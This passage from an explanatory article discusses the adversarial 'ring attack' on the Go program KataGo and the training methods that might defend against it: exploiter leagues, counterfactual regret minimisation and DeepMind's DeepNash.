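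An exploiter would need enough training time to find the ring attack, since the original adversary came to rely on rings only after it could already beat KataGo playing without search. A league that stopped its exploiters early could train KataGo on large groups short of liberties but never on the ring attack. The 2019 Jane Street post compared the blind spots of Go programs to failures that had kept AlphaStar itself from becoming clearly superhuman.

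### Equilibrium methods

Counterfactual regret minimisation, which poker programs have used to beat professionals, looks for an equilibrium directly. At every decision, it records how much better each available move would have done than the current strategy, and adds this up over many rounds. This total is the move's "regret", a different meaning from the one Tsai and colleagues use. The method then plays moves in proportion to their positive totals. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

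The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights each decision by the probability that the game would reach it if the player had tried to get there. An attacker's chance to capture a ring therefore counts even if the attacker currently never builds towards one. Once the capture's value becomes clear, the earlier moves leading to it also gain regret, and the attacker starts to play them. The defender then has a reason to learn how to respond. The method therefore covers one-sided deviations, which ordinary self-play does not.

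The full method must keep totals for every decision in the game, which is impossible for a game as large as Go. Czempin and Gleave note that the method scales poorly to large state spaces. A version for Go would need to sample positions and use a neural network to estimate the rest, so it could again miss the positions that matter.

DeepMind's DeepNash takes an approach that needs less computation. It plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of their opponent's pieces. DeepNash learns through self-play, but its reward includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy. This helps the two sides settle on a strategy instead of endlessly switching to counter each other. That strategy then becomes the next reference, and the process repeats. In Go, this could help if the program kept forgetting how to defend one kind of ring while learning to defend another.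 It wouldn't help a program that had never seen a ring captured, because the penalty changes how the agent learns from its games but gives neither side a reason to try such a long and unlikely plan.
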